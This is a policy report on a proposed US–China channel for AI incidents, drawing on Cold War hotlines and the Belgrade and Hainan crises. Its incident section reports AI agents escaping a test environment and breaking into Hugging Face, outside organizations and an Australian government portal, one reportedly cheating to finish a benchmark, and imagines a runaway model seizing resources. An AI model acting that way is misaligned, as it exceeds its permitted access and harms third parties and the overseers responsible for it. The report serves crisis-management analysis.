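# A US–China communication channel for AI crises and accidents

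## What a crisis channel does and which AI incidents it would cover

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement that lets two governments reach each other quickly when an accident, an attack or a misread signal could lead to conflict. Washington and Moscow set up the best-known one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China have several, which they designed for incidents involving ships, aircraft, nuclear weapons and cybercrime. Since 2024 researchers in both countries have proposed a channel for AI incidents, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to create one, but they published no operating rules. The White House wrote of "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council of "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two phrases mean the same thing, because the Trump administration calls all AI "super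 intelligence" (SI).

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm through malfunction, misuse, theft or loss of control. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations from the think tank IAPS, Karson and Koh define it more narrowly, as an event that endangers life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems such as a model's gradual loss of accuracy. By that standard, most of the publicly known cases from 2026 would probably not justify a call.

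The proposals respond to the fear that one government will misattribute an incident, either by blaming the wrong actor or by mistaking an accident for a deliberate act. The two sides could then escalate, each answering the other with greater force or threats. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how this could happen. An AI system gives a false warning, misclassifies something or carries out a cyber action that nobody ordered. The other government sees this as hostile. It has little time and little information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and because it already distrusts its rival, it retaliates.

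### Four arrangements that people call a hotline

Strictly, a hotline is a voice or text link reserved for urgent messages between governments. In practice, people use the word for four arrangements, which differ in who answers and whether anyone is required to call.

A leaders' line connects the offices of the two presidents, who have the authority to order a ship to turn back or a retaliation to wait. Its weakness in an AI incident is that, as Karson and Koh point out, the existing lines lack people who could describe a technical event and judge how serious it is. Taking a call at that level is also a political act, so a leader can refuse one to show anger.

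A line between ministries connects counterparts, usually defense officials or senior officers, who know the equipment and command the forces involved. Its speed depends mostly on its procedures. The Defense Telephone Link, the voice line between the US and Chinese defense ministries, requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Karson and Koh.

A point of contact is a named office or official on each side who must be reachable for a given kind of event. The arrangement is much stronger if it includes a duty to notify, which is a promise to tell the other side that a specified event has happened or is about to happen. Officials then don't have to decide during a crisis whether to call, and failing to call breaks an agreement. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, takes as a model the US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which covered nuclear weapons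 accidents and warnings of planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests that an AI version could also cover major training runs and the deployment of new military systems that use AI. Two later proposals include points of contact but no duty to notify. Xiao would begin with designated emergency contact points between agencies and let them grow into something more formal. Karson and Koh want notification to be voluntary, and they avoid the word "reporting" because it sounds like regulation.

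A standing meeting brings officials together at regular intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong, but includes no phone line. The US–China example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose an AI counterpart with four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose a more modest exchange in which technical experts regularly discuss how to test models and reduce their risks, with at most a commitment to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happens. The analyst Paul Triolo had suggested a "crisis management mechanism"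 with red lines on matters such as model theft and AI-enabled cyber operations, but MacCarthy and Schonander think this exceeds what the next round of talks can deliver. Meetings can settle in advance what the terms in an alert mean and who should receive it, though they can't deliver the alert itself when an accident happens.

### Three jobs for a channel

The simplest use of a crisis channel is to warn the other side of an accident. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military would want to tell the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that the system's behavior was unintended. The message would be most useful if it arrived before Chinese commanders had settled on their own explanation.

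A government may also need to deny responsibility or hostile plans. In 2020 US defense officials learned that the PLA was seriously worried about a surprise American attack that October. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. Ruhl counts this among the few publicly known cases in which a line seems to have calmed a situation, but adds that the evidence is thin because most crisis communications are classified and nobody can know what would have happened without the call. A guilty government would send the same denial as an innocent one, a problem that warnings mostly don't have. The receiver therefore needs to be able to check some part of the denial or have some reason to trust the person speaking.

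Karson and Koh would avoid much of this problem by keeping attribution out of the channel. Officials would use it to exchange technical facts about an incident and would discuss clearly adversarial acts by a state in another forum. This is a sensible way to protect a fragile channel from quarrels. But in the first hours of an incident, nobody may know whether a state was behind it, so officials would have to use the channel before they could tell whether the incident belonged there.

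The channel's third job is to carry requests for help or restraint. In another of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that an advanced AI system built by a laboratory in a third country has begun to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and to seek access to critical infrastructure. Beijing calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to act together. Help might mean cutting off the computers the system runs on, and restraint might mean holding back a counterattack while investigators work. These requests demand more than a warning does, because the person who answers must be able to act on them.

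### The incidents, and who would notice them

Malfunctions in military systems are the incidents most like those that existing lines already handle. The operator may know at once that it has lost contact with a system, but the nearest foreign ship or radar may be better placed to track what the system does next. It will often be fairly clear who owns the system, but less clear what the owner intends, since a drone that has lost its link and flies toward a Chinese vessel looks much like one on an attack run. If a warning system malfunctions, the side that operates it believes it is under attack, while the side that could correct the mistake has seen nothing unusual. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world to the existing defense channels, suitably adapted.

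Autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have already broken into other people's computers. In July 2026 the monitoring systems at Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, detected one in the company's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several clusters of machines over a weekend. Staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell whose model had carried it out. The agent was OpenAI's and had escaped from a test environment while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI took a week to realize this, Stimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker (2026)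 for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, rejected the idea that the agent had run amok, arguing that it had cheated to complete its task.

If the same agent had entered a Chinese government network, Chinese investigators would have seen a fast, skilled, unidentified intruder, and an American intelligence agency would have been an obvious suspect. If Chinese officials had called that week, US officials could have wrongly, but in good faith, denied any American involvement.

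Other cases took longer to surface. Vanguardia's *Informa Anthropic que sus modelos de IA hackearon a 3 organizaciones* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned its models had broken into three outside organizations only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports a fourth case. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, an agency of the Australian government, a close US ally (TechSpot, *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system*, 2026). OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays inside the Australian government too. A government can pass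 on only what its companies have noticed and chosen to tell it.

Theft of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, is harder to see because copying them leaves the originals in place. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards. The developer is the most likely to notice the theft, from access records or unusual network traffic, but the first sign could also be the model turning up somewhere else. Karson and Koh are concerned with thieves outside any government, whose copies could spread around the world beyond anyone's control. Officials in Washington would probably suspect China first. US officials and companies were already arguing in 2026 over whether Chinese firms had "distilled" American models by training their own on the outputs. Blame could also be misplaced later, if someone used the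 stolen model in an attack and the victim blamed the country where it was built. Warning Beijing early would guard against that, but it would mean admitting that an American laboratory had lost one of its most valuable secrets.

The two governments have shown the most interest in attacks by non-state groups using AI. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Xiao calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The victim may notice an attack first, or the company whose model the attackers are using may see the abuse in its records. A case in Mexico shows both detection by a company and the risk of misattribution. A hacker used Anthropic's Claude against several government agencies and turned to ChatGPT for further help. OpenAI said that it had spotted the attempts and that its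 tools had refused. The hacker remained unidentified, yet a security firm suggested a link to a foreign government, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*. No company monitors the use of open-weight models that people download and run privately. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all of China's models are open-weight, so a Chinese developer might have nothing to report about an attack that used its model.

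Developers lose control of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, when it acts against their intentions and they cannot stop it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a system acted against its developers' intentions on a small scale. The developer's staff would be the first to know if their monitoring worked. If the system evaded it, the first to notice might be a cloud provider, a stock exchange or a foreign intelligence service, as in Ruhl's scenario. A government under attack might be unable for some time to tell a runaway American model from an American cyber operation. A government that had ordered an attack could also falsely claim that it had lost control of a model.

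In nearly all of these non-military cases, a private company or the victim holds the first evidence. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and safety researchers understand the systems, while governments have the power to manage a crisis. Before one government can notify the other, someone in its own country has to tell it about the incident. Karson and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start work on the channel anyway because AI is advancing too fast to wait.

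### The existing lines

Before 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed on four arrangements that bear on the question:

- The Beijing–Washington hotline of 1998 connects the two countries' leaders.
- The MMCA, also of 1998, brings officers together regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air.
- The Defense Telephone Link of 2008 is a voice line between the two defense ministries.
- The cyber hotline of 2015 was for urgent problems that arose when one country asked the other for help with cybercrime.

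American officials have sometimes tried to reach Beijing in a crisis and got no timely reply. War on the Rocks describes waits of several days in 1999 and 12 hours in 2001, and in 2023 the defense line failed during the dispute over a Chinese balloon. Calls on an AI channel might also go unanswered. Even if someone answered, the reply might not change anything, because that official may know no more about the incident than the caller.

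## The Washington–Moscow lines that proposals take as their model

The proposals for an AI hotline, including Ruhl's, borrow from the lines between Washington and Moscow, which have the longest record of any crisis hotline. The two governments opened a text link between their leaders in 1963. In 1971 they took on a legal duty to report nuclear accidents to each other. In 1987 they agreed to set up two message centers with permanent staff, and in 2013 they extended the centers' work to cyber incidents.

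### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some exchanges between the Kremlin and the White House took as long as seven hours, Time reported shortly afterwards. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani 2013) reports that one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took more than 12 hours to process. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his telegrams by Western Union messenger. Ruhl quotes his later remark that the embassy could only pray the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

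The idea of a direct link predated the Cuban missile crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when the economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962 and the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty that June, but the talks stalled until the crisis frightened both sides.

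The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (Federation of American Scientists, 1963) on June 20, 1963. It requires each government to keep the link running and promptly deliver any message it receives to its own head of government, but it doesn't require a reply.

The Washington–Moscow link was a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as backup. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated. The United States gave Moscow teleprinters that printed the Latin alphabet, and the Soviet Union gave Washington teleprinters that printed Cyrillic (IEEE-USA InSight, 2018). The first American test message, sent on August 30, 1963, was the "quick brown fox" sentence, and operators have tested the line every hour since.

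The negotiators deliberately chose text over voice. Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador to Moscow, told The World (2013) that writing something down "tends to take some of the emotion out of it". Simon and Simon add that phone calls would have led to hasty decisions, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation, while written messages gave leaders time to consider their answers.

### Two wars in the Middle East

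The line's first serious use came in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Neither leader had used it in the three weeks before the war, as Egypt expelled UN troops from Sinai and blockaded Israel's route to the Red Sea. The first message, from Soviet premier Aleksey Kosygin, arrived at 7:59 a.m. Washington time on June 5, a few hours after the fighting began. By June 10 the two sides had exchanged 20 messages, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The archival notes to President Lyndon Johnson's first reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), show that preparing the reply took longer than sending it. Johnson approved the text 48 minutes after Kosygin's message came in, and it reached Moscow two minutes after operators sent it. The Soviet side could be much slower. Simon and Simon find that on June 6 ten hours passed between the Politburo's decision on a message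 and its transmission.

In the most instructive exchange, Johnson used the hotline to deny Soviet media reports that American forces had taken part in the attacks on Egypt. Complaints through ordinary diplomatic channels had achieved little. He told Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are", which was true because Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers since June 2 and could confirm that they had stayed at least 200 miles from the fighting, according to the notes to Johnson's message of June 6. Moscow asked its ships, which found no sign of American involvement, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting an accusation that Moscow had already dropped.

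On June 8 Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin about the attack on the USS Liberty, an American ship in the Mediterranean. Kosygin, who had not yet heard of it, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take whatever action was necessary, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Six messages followed in a little over three hours. The Americans made no counter-threat and reported that Israel was about to stop.

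Simon and Simon credit this outcome mostly to level-headed officials in Washington. They think the hotline is a poor way to negotiate, and that its speed can cut leaders off from information that arrives more slowly. On June 10 a KGB officer had orders to sound out an American official about how Washington would react to a Soviet intervention, but by the time they met for lunch the leaders had already settled the matter.

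Speed helped even less in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria were again at war with Israel. On October 23 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to protest that Israel had broken a ceasefire backed by both superpowers. His *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) arrived at 12:36 p.m., and President Richard Nixon replied 34 minutes later that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire. The next evening Brezhnev sent a harsher letter, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), which the American archives do not mark as a hotline message. In it he proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together and warned that Moscow might otherwise act alone. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that words were not working and that "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert".

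Brezhnev's letter during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war prompted a worldwide alert of US nuclear forces, Defcon III, according to the National Security Archive. On October 27, Nixon used the hotline to quote the threat back to Brezhnev and explain that Washington had taken it seriously. The historian Radchenko argues in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (2018) that Soviet conduct in the war was bad crisis management and that Moscow had no plan to undermine American influence. If so, the Americans received Brezhnev's words quickly and accurately but misjudged what he wanted.

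### The duty to report accidents

The hotline left each leader free to decide whether to send a message. The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the two governments signed on September 30, 1971, requires each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon is involved must also immediately try to make it harmless or destroy it.

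According to PNND's summary of the terms, a government must also give notice if its warning systems detect unidentified objects and this creates a risk of nuclear war, and must announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory toward the other country. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

The word "unexplained" matters most for AI because it means a government must give its warning even if it doesn't yet know the cause. A duty that began only when someone had identified the source would have been useless during the week OpenAI took to recognize its own agent in the Hugging Face intrusion.

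### Centers built for routine messages

In the early 1980s a working group led by US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted joint centers that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident and help manage a crisis. The governments agreed to centers with a narrower role. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023) cites CIA reports that the Americans had proposed several roles for the centers and that the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. The State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* states that the centers are not meant to manage crises. Their main function is to carry the notifications that arms control treaties require.

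The centers opened in April 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defense. The agreement requires the two governments to settle the scope and format of each type of message in advance, and it requires their representatives to meet at least once a year. Either side may also send a message that no treaty requires, as a gesture of goodwill.

According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's 2023 account, staff at the American center worked 24 hours a day, translated incoming messages immediately and passed them to the relevant agencies. Operators in the two capitals contacted each other every two hours to test the line. Most notices were in effect pre-authorized because the governments had agreed on the formats, so senior officials didn't have to approve each one. From 2017 to 2022, the American center sent and received nearly 12,900 notifications under New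 START alone, the treaty that then limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

So much traffic doesn't prove that the centers made war less likely, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge. Their best evidence comes from two cases. On September 11, 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert while the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the center to tell Russia that the alert was not directed at it. In 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Ministry of Defense. Russian radar picked up the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov assume that a notice sent through the Russian center would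 have reached the Ministry of Defense. That is plausible, since the center is part of the ministry, but nobody can test it. The Norwegian case does show that a warning can reach a government without reaching the people who need it.

The centers also kept working after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Moscow suspended New START in February 2023, and Washington kept sending treaty notifications until June without receiving any in return. Both sides continued to test the line and committed to keep announcing missile launches through it.

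### The cyber line and the warning of 2016

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended these arrangements to computer networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) lists three measures. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data about malicious software. Either government could use the risk reduction centers to ask about a cyber incident that worried it. In a crisis, a voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

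Washington first used this "cyber hotline" in the fall of 2016, over Russian interference in the US presidential election, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Obama had already confronted Putin in person at a summit in September, and his national security adviser, Susan Rice, had given the Russian ambassador a written warning on October 7. Rice told the committee that the line was a way to answer Russia's frequent objection that the Americans were not using the official channels. US officials sent the message by email on October 31, writing that international law, "including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace", NBC News reported.

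The line worked, and each side sent four messages, although only three of the eight had any substance. The Americans followed their warning with technical details of the intrusions, and the Russians replied that they had no connection with the activity and had suffered some of it themselves. Washington had put its complaint on record in a form that Moscow could not dismiss as improper.

The exchange produced no admission, and it came after the hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. Emptywheel's *One Day after Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) quotes an NBC report in which a senior intelligence official called the message "muddled" because it set no clear limit and named no consequences. Rice believed that Russia could have done more before the election and chose not to. She concluded that American deterrence had some effect, though she could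 not be certain. Washington had delivered at least four other warnings, so even if she was right, nobody can say how much this one contributed.

### What an AI channel could copy

The equipment and procedures would be the easiest part to copy. Text messages in the sender's own language, a backup circuit, regular tests and formats agreed in advance cost little and require no trust. Round-the-clock staffing would matter even more than it did with Moscow, because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington and office hours in one capital fall at night in the other. The 1963 requirement to deliver messages promptly would also be worth copying, but it should be extended to include the technical staff who can interpret them.

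The duty to notify is harder to transfer to AI. A possible nuclear detonation is a clear trigger, and governments own the weapons. The two sides would first have to agree on which AI events count, and each would depend on private companies to report them. Messages would also be harder to check. Johnson's denial succeeded because Soviet sailors could see the American carriers, but Chinese officials would have no such way to confirm that an American agent had escaped from a test.

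Treaties required the centers to exchange thousands of messages, and that habit kept them going when relations collapsed. The cyber arrangement had no such treaty behind it, and from 2017 to 2022 the American center logged only 26 cyber notifications, including those it exchanged with other members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe. An AI channel would probably be more like the cyber line unless Washington and Beijing gave it routine work. They could begin with daily test messages, which reveal nothing, and add notices about matters already public, such as the release of a new frontier model.

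Shared fear of nuclear war explains much of why Washington and Moscow set up the hotline and used it. It got the 1963 talks moving again after the Cuban missile crisis, and it gave Johnson and Kosygin a reason to keep writing on June 10, 1967, when a mistake could have killed millions. No AI incident has yet frightened Washington and Beijing in this way. But fear was not enough by itself, since Moscow did not use the hotline in the weeks before the 1967 Arab–Israeli war.

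Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect that Beijing would need persuading to set up its own center, because Chinese officials are not used to exchanging routine messages without constant oversight from their superiors. But China has experience with such exchanges. It shares military data with Russia and three Central Asian states under agreements from 1996 and 1997, and it has a separate agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches.

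## The Belgrade bombing of 1999 and the Hainan collision of 2001

The United States and China opened a line between their presidents in May 1998, 35 years after the Washington–Moscow hotline. In May 1999 an American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan. Beijing rejected the American account both times, which makes these cases the closest parallel to an AI accident that one government mistakes for an attack.

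### The presidential line of 1998

President Bill Clinton announced the plan for a hotline when President Jiang Zemin visited Washington in October 1997. He said it would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice", according to remarks reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. The two foreign ministers signed an agreement on what they called a "direct secure telephone link" when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright visited Beijing the next spring, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) describes the link's purpose as consultation on political, security and economic issues, and does not single out emergencies.

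The link carried voice, which the negotiators of the 1963 hotline had avoided. A text message arrives even if the other leader doesn't want to talk, but a phone call requires both leaders to agree to it. In the first call, on May 25, 1998, Clinton and Jiang talked for 40 minutes about South Asia after India's nuclear tests, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* (1998) reported. The call went well, and neither leader had anything to apologize for because neither country had caused the crisis.

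Earlier attempts to reach Chinese leaders by phone during crises had also failed, as Jim Mann recounted in the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). During border fighting in 1969, the Soviet premier, Kosygin, tried to reach Mao Zedong over a Moscow–Beijing line. The Chinese operator told him, "You are a revisionist, therefore I will not connect you." In June 1989, President George H. W. Bush tried to phone Deng Xiaoping after the killings around Tiananmen Square and got no answer.

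### Belgrade: six days without a call

The bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at 5:45 a.m. Beijing time on May 8, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. They killed three Chinese journalists and wounded about 20 embassy staff. The Chinese government protested the same day, and that afternoon a vice foreign minister summoned the American ambassador, James Sasser, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. The two governments were in contact within hours, but Clinton could not reach Jiang.

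Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that the bombing was a mistake. He also wanted his help restraining the crowds throwing rocks at the American embassy in Beijing, where Sasser was trapped. An administration source told the Los Angeles Times that Clinton had made clear he would like to speak to Jiang by phone. The Chinese did not take up the suggestion, and the hotline went unused. The declassified *Telcon with British Prime Minister Blair* (1999) shows that Clinton did reach an ally. About 22 hours after the bombing, he spoke with Blair for 20 minutes from Air Force One and mentioned that he had just made a public statement.

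On May 9 Vice President Hu Jintao went on Chinese television to support lawful protests. On May 10 Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan gave Sasser four demands: an official public apology, a thorough investigation, a published report and severe punishment of those responsible. Beijing also suspended high-level military exchanges and the human rights dialogue with the United States. Jiang spoke with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, over the Moscow–Beijing hotline on May 10, so he was evidently able to take calls but chose not to take Clinton's.

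Jiang and Clinton did not speak by phone until the night of May 14, about six and a half days after the bombing. By then the victims' ashes had arrived in China, Jiang had addressed a rally in Beijing, and Clinton had written him a letter and left a message of condolence for the Chinese people. In the call, Clinton expressed regret and promised an investigation. Jiang replied that he had noted the apology and wanted the findings made public, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000).

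### An explanation that Beijing did not believe

Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering took the American findings to Beijing in mid-June, nearly six weeks after the bombing. *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* gives the text of his presentation. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, about 300 meters from the embassy. An intelligence officer in Washington had the target's street address but needed exact coordinates. The officer took the known addresses of three buildings about a mile away, drew parallel lines from them to the target's street, and wrongly assumed that the numbers ran the same way on both streets. As a result, the method pointed to the embassy.

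Two safeguards then failed. American military and intelligence databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The databases were not independent, so comparing them could not expose the error. The officials who reviewed the target considered its military value and the danger to nearby buildings, but did not question its location. One intelligence officer suspected that it was the wrong building and was still checking when the bombs fell. Missed phone calls and a lack of follow-up on the American side had kept those doubts from senior commanders.

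Chinese officials answered that the explanation was "anything but convincing", and Pickering's own presentation helps show why. He conceded that some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory", and he had to correct the popular belief that an outdated map was the sole cause. He also acknowledged that the embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade phone book and that many American and other NATO diplomats must have visited the building. The United States had used this method of finding a target only once, yet the bombs hit only the building the crew aimed at. A listener who already distrusted Washington could easily take an account of so many unusual mistakes for a cover story.

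Pickering also tried to rebut two theories circulating in China. The first was that Washington had ordered the attack. The second was that a few officials had conspired to wreck relations with China, or had thought the embassy was helping the Yugoslav side. He answered the first mainly by arguing that the United States had nothing to gain and that Clinton had defended good relations with China against criticism at home. This was reasonable, but it could persuade only people who accepted his description of American aims. He answered the second by pointing out that the errors had arisen in three separate places, some of them as early as 1997, before anyone could have foreseen the war. This argument was stronger, though it relied on records that only the Americans held.

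China settled without accepting the US explanation for the embassy bombing. The United States agreed in July 1999 to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries, and in December to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

Clinton and Jiang did not speak for six and a half days, and Chinese disbelief of the American explanation continued after the investigation ended. A faster line would not have shortened either, because a working line already existed and Jiang declined to use it. If he had taken a call on May 8, Clinton might have obtained better police protection for the American embassy. But Clinton could not have explained the bombing, because his own government didn't yet understand it. An early guess might only have added to the contradictions that Pickering later had to clear up.

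### Hainan: the first three days

On April 1, 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 65 miles from Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was never found. The EP-3 lost its nose cone and fell thousands of feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control and landed at Lingshui, a Chinese military airfield on the island.

The timeline below combines American and Chinese accounts from four sources: the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001); Foreign Minister Tang's memoir, *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009); The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), which includes interviews with the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, and others; and ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016),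 an interview with Darryl Johnson, a senior State Department official for East Asia at the time of the collision.

| Beijing time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 1, 9:07 a.m. | The planes collide. In Washington it is just after 8 p.m. on Saturday, March 31. |
| 9:33 a.m. | The EP-3 lands at Lingshui with 24 people aboard. |
| Later that morning | Prueher starts calling the Foreign Ministry, which does not take his calls. |
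| 3 p.m. | The US Pacific Command posts a short account of the collision online. |
| Evening | Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong receives Prueher, at 7 p.m. in Darryl Johnson's memory and after 9 p.m. in Prueher's. |
| About 10 p.m. | Beijing announces the collision and blames the American plane. |
| April 2, evening | Zhou meets Prueher again and asks for an apology. |
| Late that night | President George W. Bush publicly complains that China has not given American officials timely access to the crew. |
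| April 3, 10 a.m. | Tang lands in Beijing after a trip abroad. That day Jiang demands that the United States accept full responsibility and stop its surveillance flights. |
| About midnight | The American defense attaché, Neal Sealock, sees the crew, some 63 hours after the collision. |

The silence on the first day had several causes. It was a Sunday, and Darryl Johnson recalled that nobody seemed to be at the ministry, which apparently had no equivalent of the State Department's 24-hour operations center. Tang was at the airport in Nice, and American officials later heard that most senior leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day.

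Officials in Beijing also didn't know what had happened. Admiral Dennis Blair, who then commanded US forces in the Pacific, told The Wire China that he learned at a seminar in Beijing years later that Hainan had sent up five reports, including ones from the navy, the army commander, the governor and the senior party official, and that they all differed. Chinese participants told him that their side hadn't worked out what to do. This account is secondhand, but it came from the people whose conduct it explains. If the Americans had gotten a call through that morning, the officials who answered would have had nothing reliable to tell them.

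Even an answer from the Foreign Ministry did not guarantee access to the crew. The ministry told the Americans they could see the crew on the second day, but when they reached Hainan, the officers there refused. Ted Gong, an American consular official on the island, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that the Chinese officials he met with had no telephone line to Beijing and didn't know exactly what Beijing was doing.

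It is unclear whether anyone tried the presidential line. Digital Journal, relaying other journalists' reporting, wrote that there was some talk of using it on the first evening, but that Bush and his aides thought a call would be premature. The Congressional Research Service noted speculation that private contact, perhaps over the hotline, might have produced a quiet deal sooner. Darryl Johnson's account supports this. He remembered Chinese complaints that Washington should have handled the matter at a much higher level, perhaps between presidents, before it issued a public statement. But a call on the presidential line would probably have failed. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's China analysis, recalls that Jiang, the foreign minister and the defense minister all refused to come to the phone, and Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage said in 2001 that early high-level calls had failed.

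### Two versions of the collision

In the Chinese version, Wang Wei was flying parallel to the EP-3, about 400 meters away and at the same speed, when the American plane suddenly veered into him. In the American version, the EP-3 was flying straight and level on autopilot, and Wang hit it on his third close pass.

The Congressional Research Service found the Chinese version implausible because a fighter 400 meters from a slow propeller plane should easily have been able to avoid it. US officials had also counted 44 Chinese interceptions of American surveillance flights since December, six of them within 30 feet. The agency works for the US Congress, but its argument about the two aircraft doesn't depend on trusting the American crew.

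Prueher, a former naval aviator, made the same argument to a room of Chinese officials. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counselor, noticed that the men he took for soldiers stared ahead while the diplomats looked shocked. He concluded that the military had misled the diplomats. His conclusion was a guess based on their expressions, but it fits Blair's account of conflicting reports.

The White House had its own suspicions and asked the CIA whether Beijing was testing a new president. Wilder's analysts answered that one pilot had acted recklessly. They had good grounds, because American crews had already recorded Wang flying dangerously close. Blair also saw none of the intelligence signs of a planned operation. The Americans therefore needed no help from Beijing to rule out a deliberate attack. Investigators of an AI incident might have no such record of the system's earlier behavior.

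The Americans had warned of the danger in a formal protest on December 28, 2000. A few weeks before the collision, Blair approved another warning, which the defense attaché's office delivered to Chinese military officers at a meeting. It seems to have changed nothing, and Blair could never establish whether it got any further than those officers.

### The letter and the release

Prueher thought both sides wasted the first two days arguing over blame. On the advice of Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had served on Clinton's National Security Council, he persuaded Secretary of State Colin Powell to set that question aside and look for words both governments could accept.

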